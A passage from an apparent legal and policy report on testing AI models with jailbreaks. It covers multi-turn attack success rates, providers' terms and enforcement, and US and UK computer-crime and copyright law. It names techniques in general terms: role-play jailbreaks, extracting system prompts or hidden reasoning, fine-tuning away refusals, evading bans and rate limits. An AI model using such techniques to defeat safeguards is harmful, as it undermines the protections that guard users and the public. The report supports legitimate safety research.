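No single set can be both new to the provider and open to everyone, so it makes sense to report a score for each kind of set. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether models still refuse when faced with common jailbreak techniques. An index like this is more useful if it lists each score separately, because a single average would hide the gap when a model does well on the public tests and badly on the new one.

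### When the attacker adapts

Even with all these remedies, the test is still static, whereas an adaptive attacker reads the refusal, changes the approach and tries again. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. They left adaptive attacks out because each one needs its own search against the live service, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations and requests.

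The networking and security company Cisco compared the two kinds of test on 15 closed models, using about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold, to nearly 25 per cent, when the attacker could respond to refusals. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from about 18 to 73 per cent. For the Claude models, it was in the low single digits for single messages and between 11 and 16 per cent in conversations.

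Some of the increase may come from the attacker having several chances at the same request in a conversation. But the three Amazon models in the study had lower rates in conversations than on single messages. One of them, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest conversation rate of all 15 models, at about 8 per cent, despite a fairly high rate on single messages. A tester therefore can't estimate a model's resistance to adaptive attacks by multiplying its static score by a standard factor, and a ranking based on static scores may put the models in the wrong order.

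The main figure in Gray Swan's tracker for chemical and biological requests is the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, this was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests about chemical weapons. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that the safeguards in both domains weakened under sustained pressure. Similarly, Davies's team at the AI Security Institute eventually jailbroke every system it tested, including those that took hours.

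## What providers' terms forbid and how they enforce them

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid jailbreaking without their permission in the terms that come with an account or an API key, and neither makes a general exception for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of Google, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney also prohibited jailbreaks. According to CryptoSlate, the social network X, where people can use Grok, added jailbreaking to its list of prohibited misuse in 2026. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, has separate terms.

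### Which terms apply

Which contract applies depends on how the tester accesses the model. People with personal ChatGPT accounts accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026. Claude users accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025. OpenAI's separate *Europe Terms of Use*, for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain the same ban on bypassing safety measures.

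API and business customers accept different contracts. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates OpenAI's current Services Agreement to 1 January 2026 and Anthropic's Commercial Terms to 17 June 2025.

Each company also has a usage policy that applies in addition to these contracts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) take effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas lists 12 November 2026 as the effective date of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Anthropic also applies its policy to people who reach Claude through a cloud company, a reseller or another company's product, so a tester can't avoid it by using one of those routes.

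The table compares the main clauses. For OpenAI's business customers, it uses the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement, which is no longer current.

| Kind of clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbids it to consumers and businesses, along with "unsolicited safety testing" | Forbids it without prior authorisation and names jailbreaking as an example |
| Prohibited content | Forbids use for weapons, malicious hacking, sexual content about minors and other listed purposes | Has a similar list and also forbids all sexually explicit content |
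| Automated querying | Forbids consumers to extract output by program; allows API customers to automate within limits | Forbids consumers to use bots or scripts; allows automation with an API key |
| Training on outputs | Forbids it for models meant to compete with or replace OpenAI's | Forbids it for any AI model without prior authorisation |
| Publishing results | Has no express ban for consumers; restricts businesses' use of its name | Has no express ban for consumers, but forbids conduct that could harm its reputation |
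| Exceptions | Grants them case by case to specific partners | Grants authorisation in advance, and separate contracts to some governments |

### Jailbreaks and plain requests

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers more than jailbreaks. Under its plain wording, a tester could breach it by sending HarmBench's requests without a jailbreak template, even if the model refused every one. OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited", but the natural meaning is testing the company did not ask for. The rule was already in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025).

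The 2026 policy also allows customers to use OpenAI's models for evaluation and benchmarking, which a tester might argue includes jailbreak benchmarks. But this permission appears among the rules on training other models and applies only within the limits set there, so it probably doesn't override a separate ban. On a cautious reading, a tester needs an invitation to test whether a model will explain how to build a bomb, though not to measure how well it does mathematics.

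Anthropic's clause forbids intentionally bypassing or interfering with guardrails, including by telling the model to produce harmful output. A jailbreak clearly falls under this. A plain harmful request is a less clear case. It does tell the model to produce harmful output, but someone who asks directly and is refused has hardly bypassed anything. Anthropic also states that triggering one of its automatic blocks is not in itself a sign of a violation. A refused plain request is therefore weak evidence of a breach, though sending a thousand in an hour might still attract attention.

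OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) required customers to follow the company's policies, but their list of restrictions did not mention bypassing safeguards. By May 2025, OpenAI had updated the terms to ban bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations".

### Prohibited content

A tester's purpose matters more under some rules than others. OpenAI mostly forbids using its services for particular purposes, such as weapons development. Someone who asks about a nerve agent to see whether the model refuses is not developing a weapon, and could reasonably argue that only the bans on bypassing safeguards and on unsolicited testing apply. Some of Anthropic's rules forbid the act itself, such as creating malware or generating sexually explicit content, so a successful jailbreak could break them whatever the tester intended.

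Neither company makes an exception for tests that produce sexual material about children. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports, and Anthropic reports them to the relevant authorities.

Anthropic allows users to look for flaws in other systems with Claude if they own the system, have the owner's authorisation to test it, or are working within an authorised bug bounty. This exception lifts only the rules on compromising computers and networks. It does not permit attacks on Claude itself, because the ban on jailbreaking is in a different part of the policy.

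### Automated querying

A tester with a personal account has to enter each attempt by hand. Anthropic bars consumers from using a bot or script without its permission, and OpenAI bars them from extracting output "automatically or programmatically". At one attempt a minute, the first stage of Timm and colleagues' test would take 1,000 hours per model.

A large test therefore has to go through the API, even though the app may behave differently. The companies sell API access for automated use but still restrict it. OpenAI's May 2025 contract forbids customers from bypassing rate or usage limits. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, so a tester can't spread a collection over ten accounts to make the traffic less noticeable.

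Some projects run public contests in which many people attack the same models. OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires the company's approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models. The requirement doesn't apply to an ordinary product with a model built in, but it could apply to a website where contestants choose a model and try to jailbreak it.

### Using the outputs

The rules on training also affect testers who don't plan to build a chat model. A tester would need permission to train a judge like HarmBench's classifier on Claude's replies, because Anthropic's policy applies to any AI model, not only competing ones. Google's Gemini API terms are narrower and forbid using the service to develop models that compete with it.

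OpenAI's ban applies only to models intended as alternatives to its own. Besides copying replies, it forbids using OpenAI's models to label, score or rank material for another model's training, or to select or filter the training data. It also applies to people who do this for someone else, and to results first produced in an evaluation. A tester who graded jailbroken replies with a GPT model and then gave the labelled set to a rival developer for refusal training could break this rule. Publishing the same scores in a paper would not break it, unless the tester supplied them for that purpose.

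### Publishing results

Neither company's consumer terms expressly forbid publishing test results. But Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including to its reputation. A report that Claude gave out dangerous instructions could damage that reputation, as could an accurate complaint about Anthropic's prices. Because the clause governs use of the service, Anthropic would have a better case against a tester who broke other rules to get the results than against someone who only wrote about them.

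OpenAI's May 2025 contract for business customers has a "no publicity" clause. Neither side may use the other's name on its website, in media or in marketing, or make a public statement about their relationship, without written permission. Read literally, this would stop a customer from naming OpenAI in a published test report. The clause's heading and its mention of marketing suggest that it is meant to prevent unauthorised endorsements, but a tester with a business account has reason to ask permission before publishing.

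### Exceptions

A tester who wants to be certain that their work is allowed needs written permission. OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some rules after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what precautions they will take. The exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a university laboratory could not pass its permission on to another laboratory.

Anthropic has programmes that adjust its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. These help professionals whose legitimate work keeps triggering a filter, but don't authorise them to jailbreak the remaining safeguards. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes contracts that adapt the rules for government customers, but these don't help independent researchers. Bug bounties, including the one OpenAI (2026) opened in March for safety problems, invite some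 kinds of testing under their own conditions.

### From a warning to a closed account

The usual penalty is loss of access. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or close their accounts, even if it only suspects a violation. An earlier version of its *Usage Policy* described what the company might do if it learned of a violation. The newer wording suits automated monitoring, which finds suspicious patterns more easily than it proves intent. A tester can therefore lose an account before anyone has established the purpose of the test.

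Opening a new account after a ban is a separate violation, and so is giving a banned person access to an existing account. A suspended researcher therefore can't finish the test on a colleague's account without putting that account at risk too. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers often need the same access for other work, so a suspension over one safety test can interrupt unrelated projects.

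OpenAI's business customers have more protection than its individual users. Under the May 2025 business contract, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify customers before suspending them, though it can act without notice where necessary. It must also try to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Before ending the contract for a serious breach, OpenAI must give written notice and allow the customer 30 days to fix the breach. The consumer terms include no such period, but individuals can appeal through the support team.

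Appeals were less common in early 2024. Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies and found that none had a full appeals process, although OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had partial ones. Anthropic had none then, but its consumer terms now refer users to an appeals procedure. In the same comparison, only OpenAI and Anthropic fully disclosed how they enforced their rules.

Business customers can also lose OpenAI's coverage for certain copyright and other intellectual property claims over its models' output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases in which the customer disabled or ignored safety features. If a customer published a protected work that a jailbroken model had reproduced, the customer would probably have to defend any resulting claim alone.

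Testing with a collection can also make its jailbreaks less effective. Anthropic lets consumers opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the opt-out doesn't apply to conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic can use to improve its detection of harmful content. A tester who pastes unpublished jailbreaks into the Claude app may therefore help Anthropic block them. In its May 2025 business contract, OpenAI promised not to use customers' content to improve its services without their agreement, though it could use the content to prevent abuse.

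OpenAI reserves the right to enforce rules it has not enforced before, so a tester can't treat months of running jailbreaks without a warning as permission.

### Three cases

The best-known suspension involved an image generator, not a chat model. In January 2024, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reported that Midjourney could produce near-copies of scenes and characters from films. Midjourney suspended Southen's account. Longpre and colleagues cite the pair's report as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so its account of the dispute is his side. The paper's own comparison lists Midjourney as having a partial appeals process but not disclosing its reasons for enforcement. Southen's prompts were mostly short and ordinary, which shows that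 a tester can lose an account without using anything like a jailbreak.

In September 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to some users who had tried to get its new o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning, the text it generates before its answer. The emails accused them of circumventing safeguards and threatened to cut off their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for generative AI at Mozilla, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. OpenAI had said at o1's launch that it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor the model's unfiltered reasoning. OpenAI's November 2026 policy explicitly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning through circumvention.

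In the third case, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the company's terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry and that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation.

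The clause at issue in Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, forbids customers to access the service to build a competing product or train competing models without express approval. It doesn't mention safety evaluation, so Anthropic's allowance was a decision about how to apply its terms to one competitor, and other laboratories can't rely on it as a right.

None of these companies is known to have sued the testers. They instead used their control over accounts, which is faster and cheaper than suing.

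### What a claim for damages would require

A provider could still sue for breach of contract. California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms, and under that law a company seeking damages must show that a valid contract existed, that it met its own obligations, that the user broke a term and that the breach caused the company a loss.

A provider suing a tester for breaking its terms could often prove the breach easily, since its logs would contain the jailbreak, but it would have more trouble proving a loss. An API customer pays for every attempt, so the test may earn the provider money. The provider might claim the cost of investigating the traffic, but it would have to separate this from the cost of its routine monitoring. If customers left after the tester published, the provider would need to show that they left because of the breach and not because of the flaw itself or the news coverage.

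The contracts also limit what each side can recover. OpenAI's May 2025 business contract normally excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not when a customer breaks the usage rules, which include the ban on bypassing safeguards. A separate clause caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A tester who paid $2,000 in that period would therefore owe at most $2,000 for an ordinary breach, even if OpenAI proved a larger loss.

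The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and OpenAI might argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies. The tester could reply that a careful test meant to find flaws is not misconduct in the ordinary sense. The cap also does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. If a member of the public sued OpenAI over harm caused by instructions that a tester had extracted and published, the tester's organisation might have to pay for OpenAI's defence.

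OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms cap the companies' liability but not the user's. Anthropic also requires individual users to indemnify it for losses from an actual or alleged breach of its terms, including reasonable legal fees. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause in full against a consumer, but a researcher without legal support may not want to rely on that.

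Most disputes under OpenAI's consumer terms go to private arbitration after an attempt to settle them informally. However, OpenAI can skip both steps and ask a court for an order to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services. Such an order would suit a provider that wants the testing to end and has little loss to prove.

Such claims against AI testers appear to be very rare. The AI cases that Longpre and colleagues describe involve suspended accounts. The lawsuits against academics that they mention involved computer security research, and the cease-and-desist letters involved social media research. They report that the possibility of a lawsuit discourages some researchers, so these clauses would affect more people than those who face claims.

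### How the rules affect five testers

An academic who uses a personal account must follow the consumer terms. These forbid her to automate the test, and even pasting in a jailbreak by hand breaks the ban on bypassing safeguards. The API allows automation, but that ban still applies. If she registered with a university email address, both companies may link her account to the university's business account, whose administrator may then be able to monitor it. She is most likely to lose access to the service, so it makes sense to seek permission first and to run the test from an account that her other research doesn't depend on. Using a separate account to evade enforcement, however, would be a further breach.

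Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic exempts jailbreaks that a company sends to the provider's model through its own product, even though the company wrote the system prompt and operates the application. The company can freely test its own code, filters and access controls, as long as it doesn't bypass the provider's safeguards in the process. It also has the most to lose from a suspension, which could take the product offline for all its customers. It should get written approval that names the application, the dates and the kinds of attack, and ask for a contact who can restore access if automated monitoring flags the test.

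A rival laboratory faces both the ban on bypassing safeguards and the limits on competing products. It may compare its model with OpenAI's on ordinary benchmarks, but it needs an invitation to run safety tests. It must also keep the results away from its training teams if the results would serve as labels, rewards or training examples. This is hard because the people who evaluate safety at a laboratory often work closely with those who train its models. A separate team with its own logs would make it easier to show what happened to the outputs.

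A journalist who wants to check one published jailbreak must follow the same rules as any other user. Anthropic exempts journalism from its ban on surveillance, but has no such exception for jailbreaking. A journalist who has never opened an account has accepted no terms, and can report on someone else's test without breaking a contract. Asking a source to run new jailbreaks is riskier for a journalist with a Claude account, because Anthropic forbids its users to help others break its terms.

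Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer needs no account with the developer, so the model's licence sets the rules. These licences differ. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the files if they keep the copyright notice. Meta's Llama licences incorporate an acceptable use policy, and the version for Llama 3.2 forbids deliberately circumventing safety measures. Meta can't suspend a downloaded copy, but it could end the licence and claim that further use infringes its rights.

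Even when the tested model runs locally, if the tester sends its replies to GPT or Claude for grading, that model's provider receives the harmful material and its usage policy applies. Running the grading model locally too avoids this problem and keeps the replies out of another company's logs.

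## When testing another company's model could break the law

Two US statutes matter most to people who test models without permission. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. No court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak sent from the tester's own account violates either law.

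### Authorisation under the CFAA

The CFAA's broadest offence is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". It applies to practically every computer connected to the internet. Someone who logs in with a stolen password acts without authorization, because they had no permission to use the computer. Under the Act, a person who does have permission exceeds authorized access by using it to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

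A first offence is usually a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison. It becomes a felony, punishable by up to five years, if the offender acted for financial gain, was furthering another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Companies can also sue under the Act, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an incident can count toward that amount, so the wages of two engineers who spent a week tracing a tester's traffic might be enough.

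Courts disagreed for years about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not broken the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of the computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that it depends on whether the person is entitled to access the information, regardless of their motive.

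In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close off part of a computer, or whether a contract or policy can too. If a contract is enough, a provider might argue that its ban on jailbreaking puts some of the model's replies off limits.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., considered whether researchers could be prosecuted for breaking websites' terms. The computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove planned to create fictitious profiles on job websites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated against some users. The sites' terms forbade false information, and the researchers sued the government because they feared prosecution. The judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He then dismissed the case as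 moot, without deciding whether a prosecution would have violated the researchers' freedom of speech.

*Sandvig* helps testers because Wilson and Mislove were also looking for faults in a company's algorithm without its consent. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and the two researchers did not plan to get past any safeguard. Their fictitious job seekers would have used the sites much as real ones do.

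A company can also withdraw its permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A tester who opens a new account after the provider has clearly told them to stay away is therefore at much greater risk than one who breaks the terms from an account in good standing. It is less clear whether an automated suspension notice has the same effect as a cease-and-desist letter.

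### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

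Whether a jailbreak test qualifies depends partly on what the tester is looking for. A test of whether a model will help users write malware fits the definition fairly well, but a test for racial bias or abusive text is harder to fit because a biased or abusive answer is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense.

The definition closely follows the wording of a DMCA exemption for security research, and two US agencies have taken different positions on how broadly that wording applies. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, argued that a model's tendency to produce biased, discriminatory or infringing output might be a "security flaw or vulnerability". The Copyright Office declined to adopt this reading, partly because nobody had formally asked it to expand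 the exemption. The Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. The letter suggests that the department has little interest in prosecuting such work, but it doesn't change the department's charging policy.

Another part of the policy may help testers whose work falls outside the definition. Under it, prosecutors should not charge someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking the terms of a service open to the public. They should bring this charge only if the computer's code or configuration, and not just a contract, restricts the access.

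The policy guides federal prosecutors but gives defendants no rights in court, and the Justice Department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their states' computer crime laws, or private companies, so a provider could sue over a test that the department would regard as good-faith research.

### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

The argument against treating a jailbreak as unauthorised access is that the tester has a valid account, and the provider invites account holders to type text into the model. A jailbreak is text, and it does not open a file or reach another part of the computer. In *Van Buren*'s terms, the gate to the model was already up, and the tester merely used the model for a forbidden purpose, as Van Buren used the police database.

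A refusal also differs from a locked file in that it depends on the wording of the request and partly on chance. If a model refuses a question nine times and answers it the tenth, it is hard to say when the tester entered a closed area. The reply did not exist until the model wrote it, so the tester arguably did not take it from anywhere.

A provider could reply that its filters are code, not just contract terms. It built them to stop certain information from reaching users, and the tester disguised a request to get that information. On this view, a filter that checks every message is a gate, even though it checks what a message contains instead of who sent it. The provider could add that the information was already in the computer, stored in the model's weights, and that it had told the tester in its terms that they were not entitled to it.

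The first argument seems stronger when a jailbreak only makes the model write forbidden text. The CFAA restricts access to computers, but here the provider objects to what the model wrote. A tester who obtains a harmful answer has accessed the same model as every other customer.

The provider has a better argument when the jailbreak retrieves stored information that the provider keeps from users, such as a secret system prompt or another customer's conversation. In a 2025 lawsuit that included a CFAA claim, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, alleged that its competitor Pathway Medical had used prompts to extract the chatbot's system prompt. Companies are therefore willing to make this argument, but the complaint is not evidence that a court would accept it.

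The risk is also greater when the model can use tools. If a tester gets an AI agent to open files in a stranger's account, the agent has accessed data that is off limits in the sense used in *Van Buren*. If the provider allows a second account, the tester can avoid this by setting up two accounts with invented data and testing whether the agent leaks information from one to the other.

Besides its access offences, the CFAA makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and so intentionally cause unauthorised damage. Damage can mean making a system unavailable as well as deleting data. Running a jailbreak collection at an ordinary pace is unlikely to do either. A tester who deliberately overloaded the service to see whether its filters failed under strain would have a much weaker defence.

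### Digital locks and the 2024 petition

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Copyright owners can sue over violations, but criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

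Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses of copyrighted works from section 1201 for the next three years. The Librarian acts on a recommendation from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult NTIA. People who want an exemption must show that section 1201 itself is preventing or is likely to prevent a lawful use.

For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported him but wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The supporters came to call this trustworthiness research. A group of academics, including some of Longpre's co-authors, joined them.

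The supporters said that providers kept researchers out with account requirements, request limits, and safeguards against harmful output. They feared that getting around any of these could violate section 1201. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not help because bias and discrimination are not necessarily security problems.

Groups representing app developers, copyright owners and the companies that license DVD and Blu-ray copy protection opposed the petition. They argued that the exemption was too broad and might cover a disc player with an AI feature. They also said the supporters hadn't identified any digital lock that researchers needed to break. According to the opponents, the real obstacle was the providers' terms, and the Copyright Office has no power to excuse a breach of contract.

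Before assessing the proposal, Shira Perlmutter, the Register, narrowed it to research on generative AI systems that companies run as online services, because the supporters had not shown that researchers faced the same problems with models on their own computers. She also dropped a condition that the system's owner or operator had to authorise the work. The researchers' complaint was that providers wouldn't do so, and the condition would have made the exemption useless to them.

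She agreed with the supporters that parts of an AI service, such as its user interface, are probably copyrighted, although it isn't settled whether the model itself is. She also agreed that the research was probably lawful under copyright law. If it infringed at all, she wrote, all four factors that courts use to assess fair use would favour the researchers.

Perlmutter nevertheless recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024, because the supporters had not shown that section 1201 was stopping their research. An exemption would not have removed the obstacle, since providers could still close accounts and change models. She also found it unlikely that section 1201 applied to the techniques the researchers had described.

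The Library of Congress (2024) issued the final rule on Perlmutter's recommendation, with effect from 28 October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the refusal, but the headline alone could easily mislead readers, because the Office thought the work probably did not need an exemption under this section. Perlmutter gave this as a reason against granting one, since it might have implied that anyone who did similar work outside its limits was breaking the law.

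### Which techniques the Office considered

The table summarises the Office's views on the techniques in the record.

| Technique | Within section 1201? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | No | The login system receives valid credentials and works as usual |
| Spacing out automated requests to stay within a limit | Probably not | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
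| Changing internet addresses to avoid a limit | Probably not | The limit doesn't effectively control access to a work |
| Sending jailbreak prompts | Probably not | The system appears to process them like other prompts |
| Fine-tuning a model until it stops refusing | Probably not | Safety training is unlikely to be an effective access control |
| Hacking the login system | Possibly | A login system is a standard example of an access control |

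On account access, the U.S. Copyright Office relied on a series of federal trial court decisions, most of which had held that entering a valid password does not circumvent a login system, even if the person had no right to use that password. The Office added that it did not approve of this conduct. A tester who returns after a ban may therefore comply with section 1201 but still break the provider's terms, or even violate the CFAA if the provider has clearly withdrawn permission.

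Rate limits failed the definition for a different reason. Unlike a password system, which requires the user to supply something to get in, a rate limit only requires the user to wait, and someone who has reached it already has access to the service. The Office also noted that OpenAI's own documentation explained how to avoid errors by adding longer and longer delays between requests.

In her reasoning on jailbreaks, Perlmutter divided safeguards into filters outside the model, hidden instructions such as system prompts, and safety training. She concluded that none of them requires the user to supply information or follow a process before getting access. An almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass the filters and produce a reply. The boundary between allowed and forbidden prompts is also unclear, because many safeguards work by estimating probabilities. In one study she cited, OpenAI's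 filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

Even if a safeguard did count as a lock, a jailbreak would probably not break it. Perlmutter's example was a chatbot that refuses a question about malware but answers when the user hides the question in a role-play. This defeats the safeguard's purpose, but nothing in the record showed that the system processes such a message differently from any other. She thought jailbreaks that add seemingly random text to a request were the most like traditional circumvention, but she doubted that they bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does.

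NTIA agreed with nearly all of this analysis but still supported an exemption. It disagreed about jailbreaks that make a model reveal a system prompt it was trained to keep secret. NTIA viewed the training as a technological measure that the jailbreak circumvents to gain access to the hidden text. This argument is stronger than one about ordinary harmful output, because the system prompt already exists and might be a copyrighted work. The argument would not apply to Claude's published system prompts. Perlmutter was not persuaded, but a court could side with NTIA.

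The two agencies also read the evidence of harm differently. NTIA gave weight to academics who said section 1201 discouraged them. Perlmutter wanted an example of a project that somebody had changed or dropped because of it, and found none. One study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts got accounts suspended, but its researchers did not mention any fear of section 1201. After Midjourney banned Reid Southen, he opened two more accounts to finish his project. Midjourney banned those too, but there was no sign that it had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

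The supporters also pointed to OpenAI's lawsuit with the New York Times, in which OpenAI described the newspaper's tests of its models as hacking. The Office found no clear link between that accusation and section 1201, but the accusation does show how a provider may describe unwelcome testing in court.

Perlmutter's analysis is the most detailed official view of how section 1201 applies to jailbreaks, and it favours testers. But she was deciding whether to grant an exemption, based on what she repeatedly called a thin record, and her conclusions don't bind judges. She also wrote that she would have had significant reservations about an exemption for testing on other people's servers, because it could be abused and leave providers to pay for the computing.

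The existing exemption for security research gives limited help to people testing hosted models. It covers work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Buying API access doesn't mean acquiring the provider's servers, so a tester would need the provider's authorisation to qualify, and a tester who has that authorisation has little need of an exemption.

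### The round that began in 2026

Petitions for new exemptions in the next round were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Copyright Office published a notice that grouped them into ten classes for public comment. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and now needs a full review. The exemption for security research should therefore continue until October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

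The U.S. Copyright Office's overview identifies only one of the ten classes by number, Class 8, which covers repairing computer programs and the devices that contain them. The overview doesn't show whether any class covers AI research, so anyone planning to comment will need to check the descriptions in the notice. An AI exemption could not come from the simplified renewal process, because the 2024 refusal left no exemption to renew. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, supporters will have to wait for the following round.

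Supporters of a proposed exemption and neutral commenters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If there is a class on AI research, Perlmutter's 2024 recommendation shows what evidence was missing last time. A tester who dropped a project on a lawyer's advice about section 1201 could supply a useful example, especially if the advice identified the lock and the copyrighted work behind it. Another general statement that the law discourages research would probably not help much.

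### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

Microsoft has used both statutes against people it accuses of abusing AI models. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft alleged that they used stolen API keys, which identify paying customers, to reach its Azure OpenAI Service. It said they then built software that let other people generate images through the stolen accounts, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. According to the complaint, the software was also designed to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts that might have triggered its filters. Microsoft later said the images included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

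Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and federal racketeering law. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the company said was central to the operation.

Microsoft alleged that the abusers not only bypassed filters but also used accounts without permission, made other customers pay for their requests and sold the results of the bypass to strangers. Using the accounts without permission would be access "without authorization" under even a narrow reading of the CFAA. A researcher does none of these things beyond bypassing filters if she runs a jailbreak collection from her own paid account, keeps the harmful replies private and tells the provider what she found.

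Good intentions would not protect a researcher who used somebody else's API key. Exposed keys sometimes turn up in public code repositories, and testing with one is unauthorised access even if the jailbreak is harmless. The key's owner may also get a large bill.

Section 1201 might fit the Microsoft case less well than the CFAA does. If the defendants only entered stolen but working keys, they could cite the decisions on valid passwords that the Copyright Office relied on in 2024. Those decisions don't affect the CFAA claim, because the keys' owners had not agreed to share them.

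### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act can apply to a tester in Britain who uses a server in the United States. Intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer through an unauthorised act carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

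Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access "of the kind in question" and no consent from anyone who does. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, interpreted these words in a 1999 case about an American Express employee who had permission to view certain customers' accounts but looked at others and passed on the details. The judges held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind.

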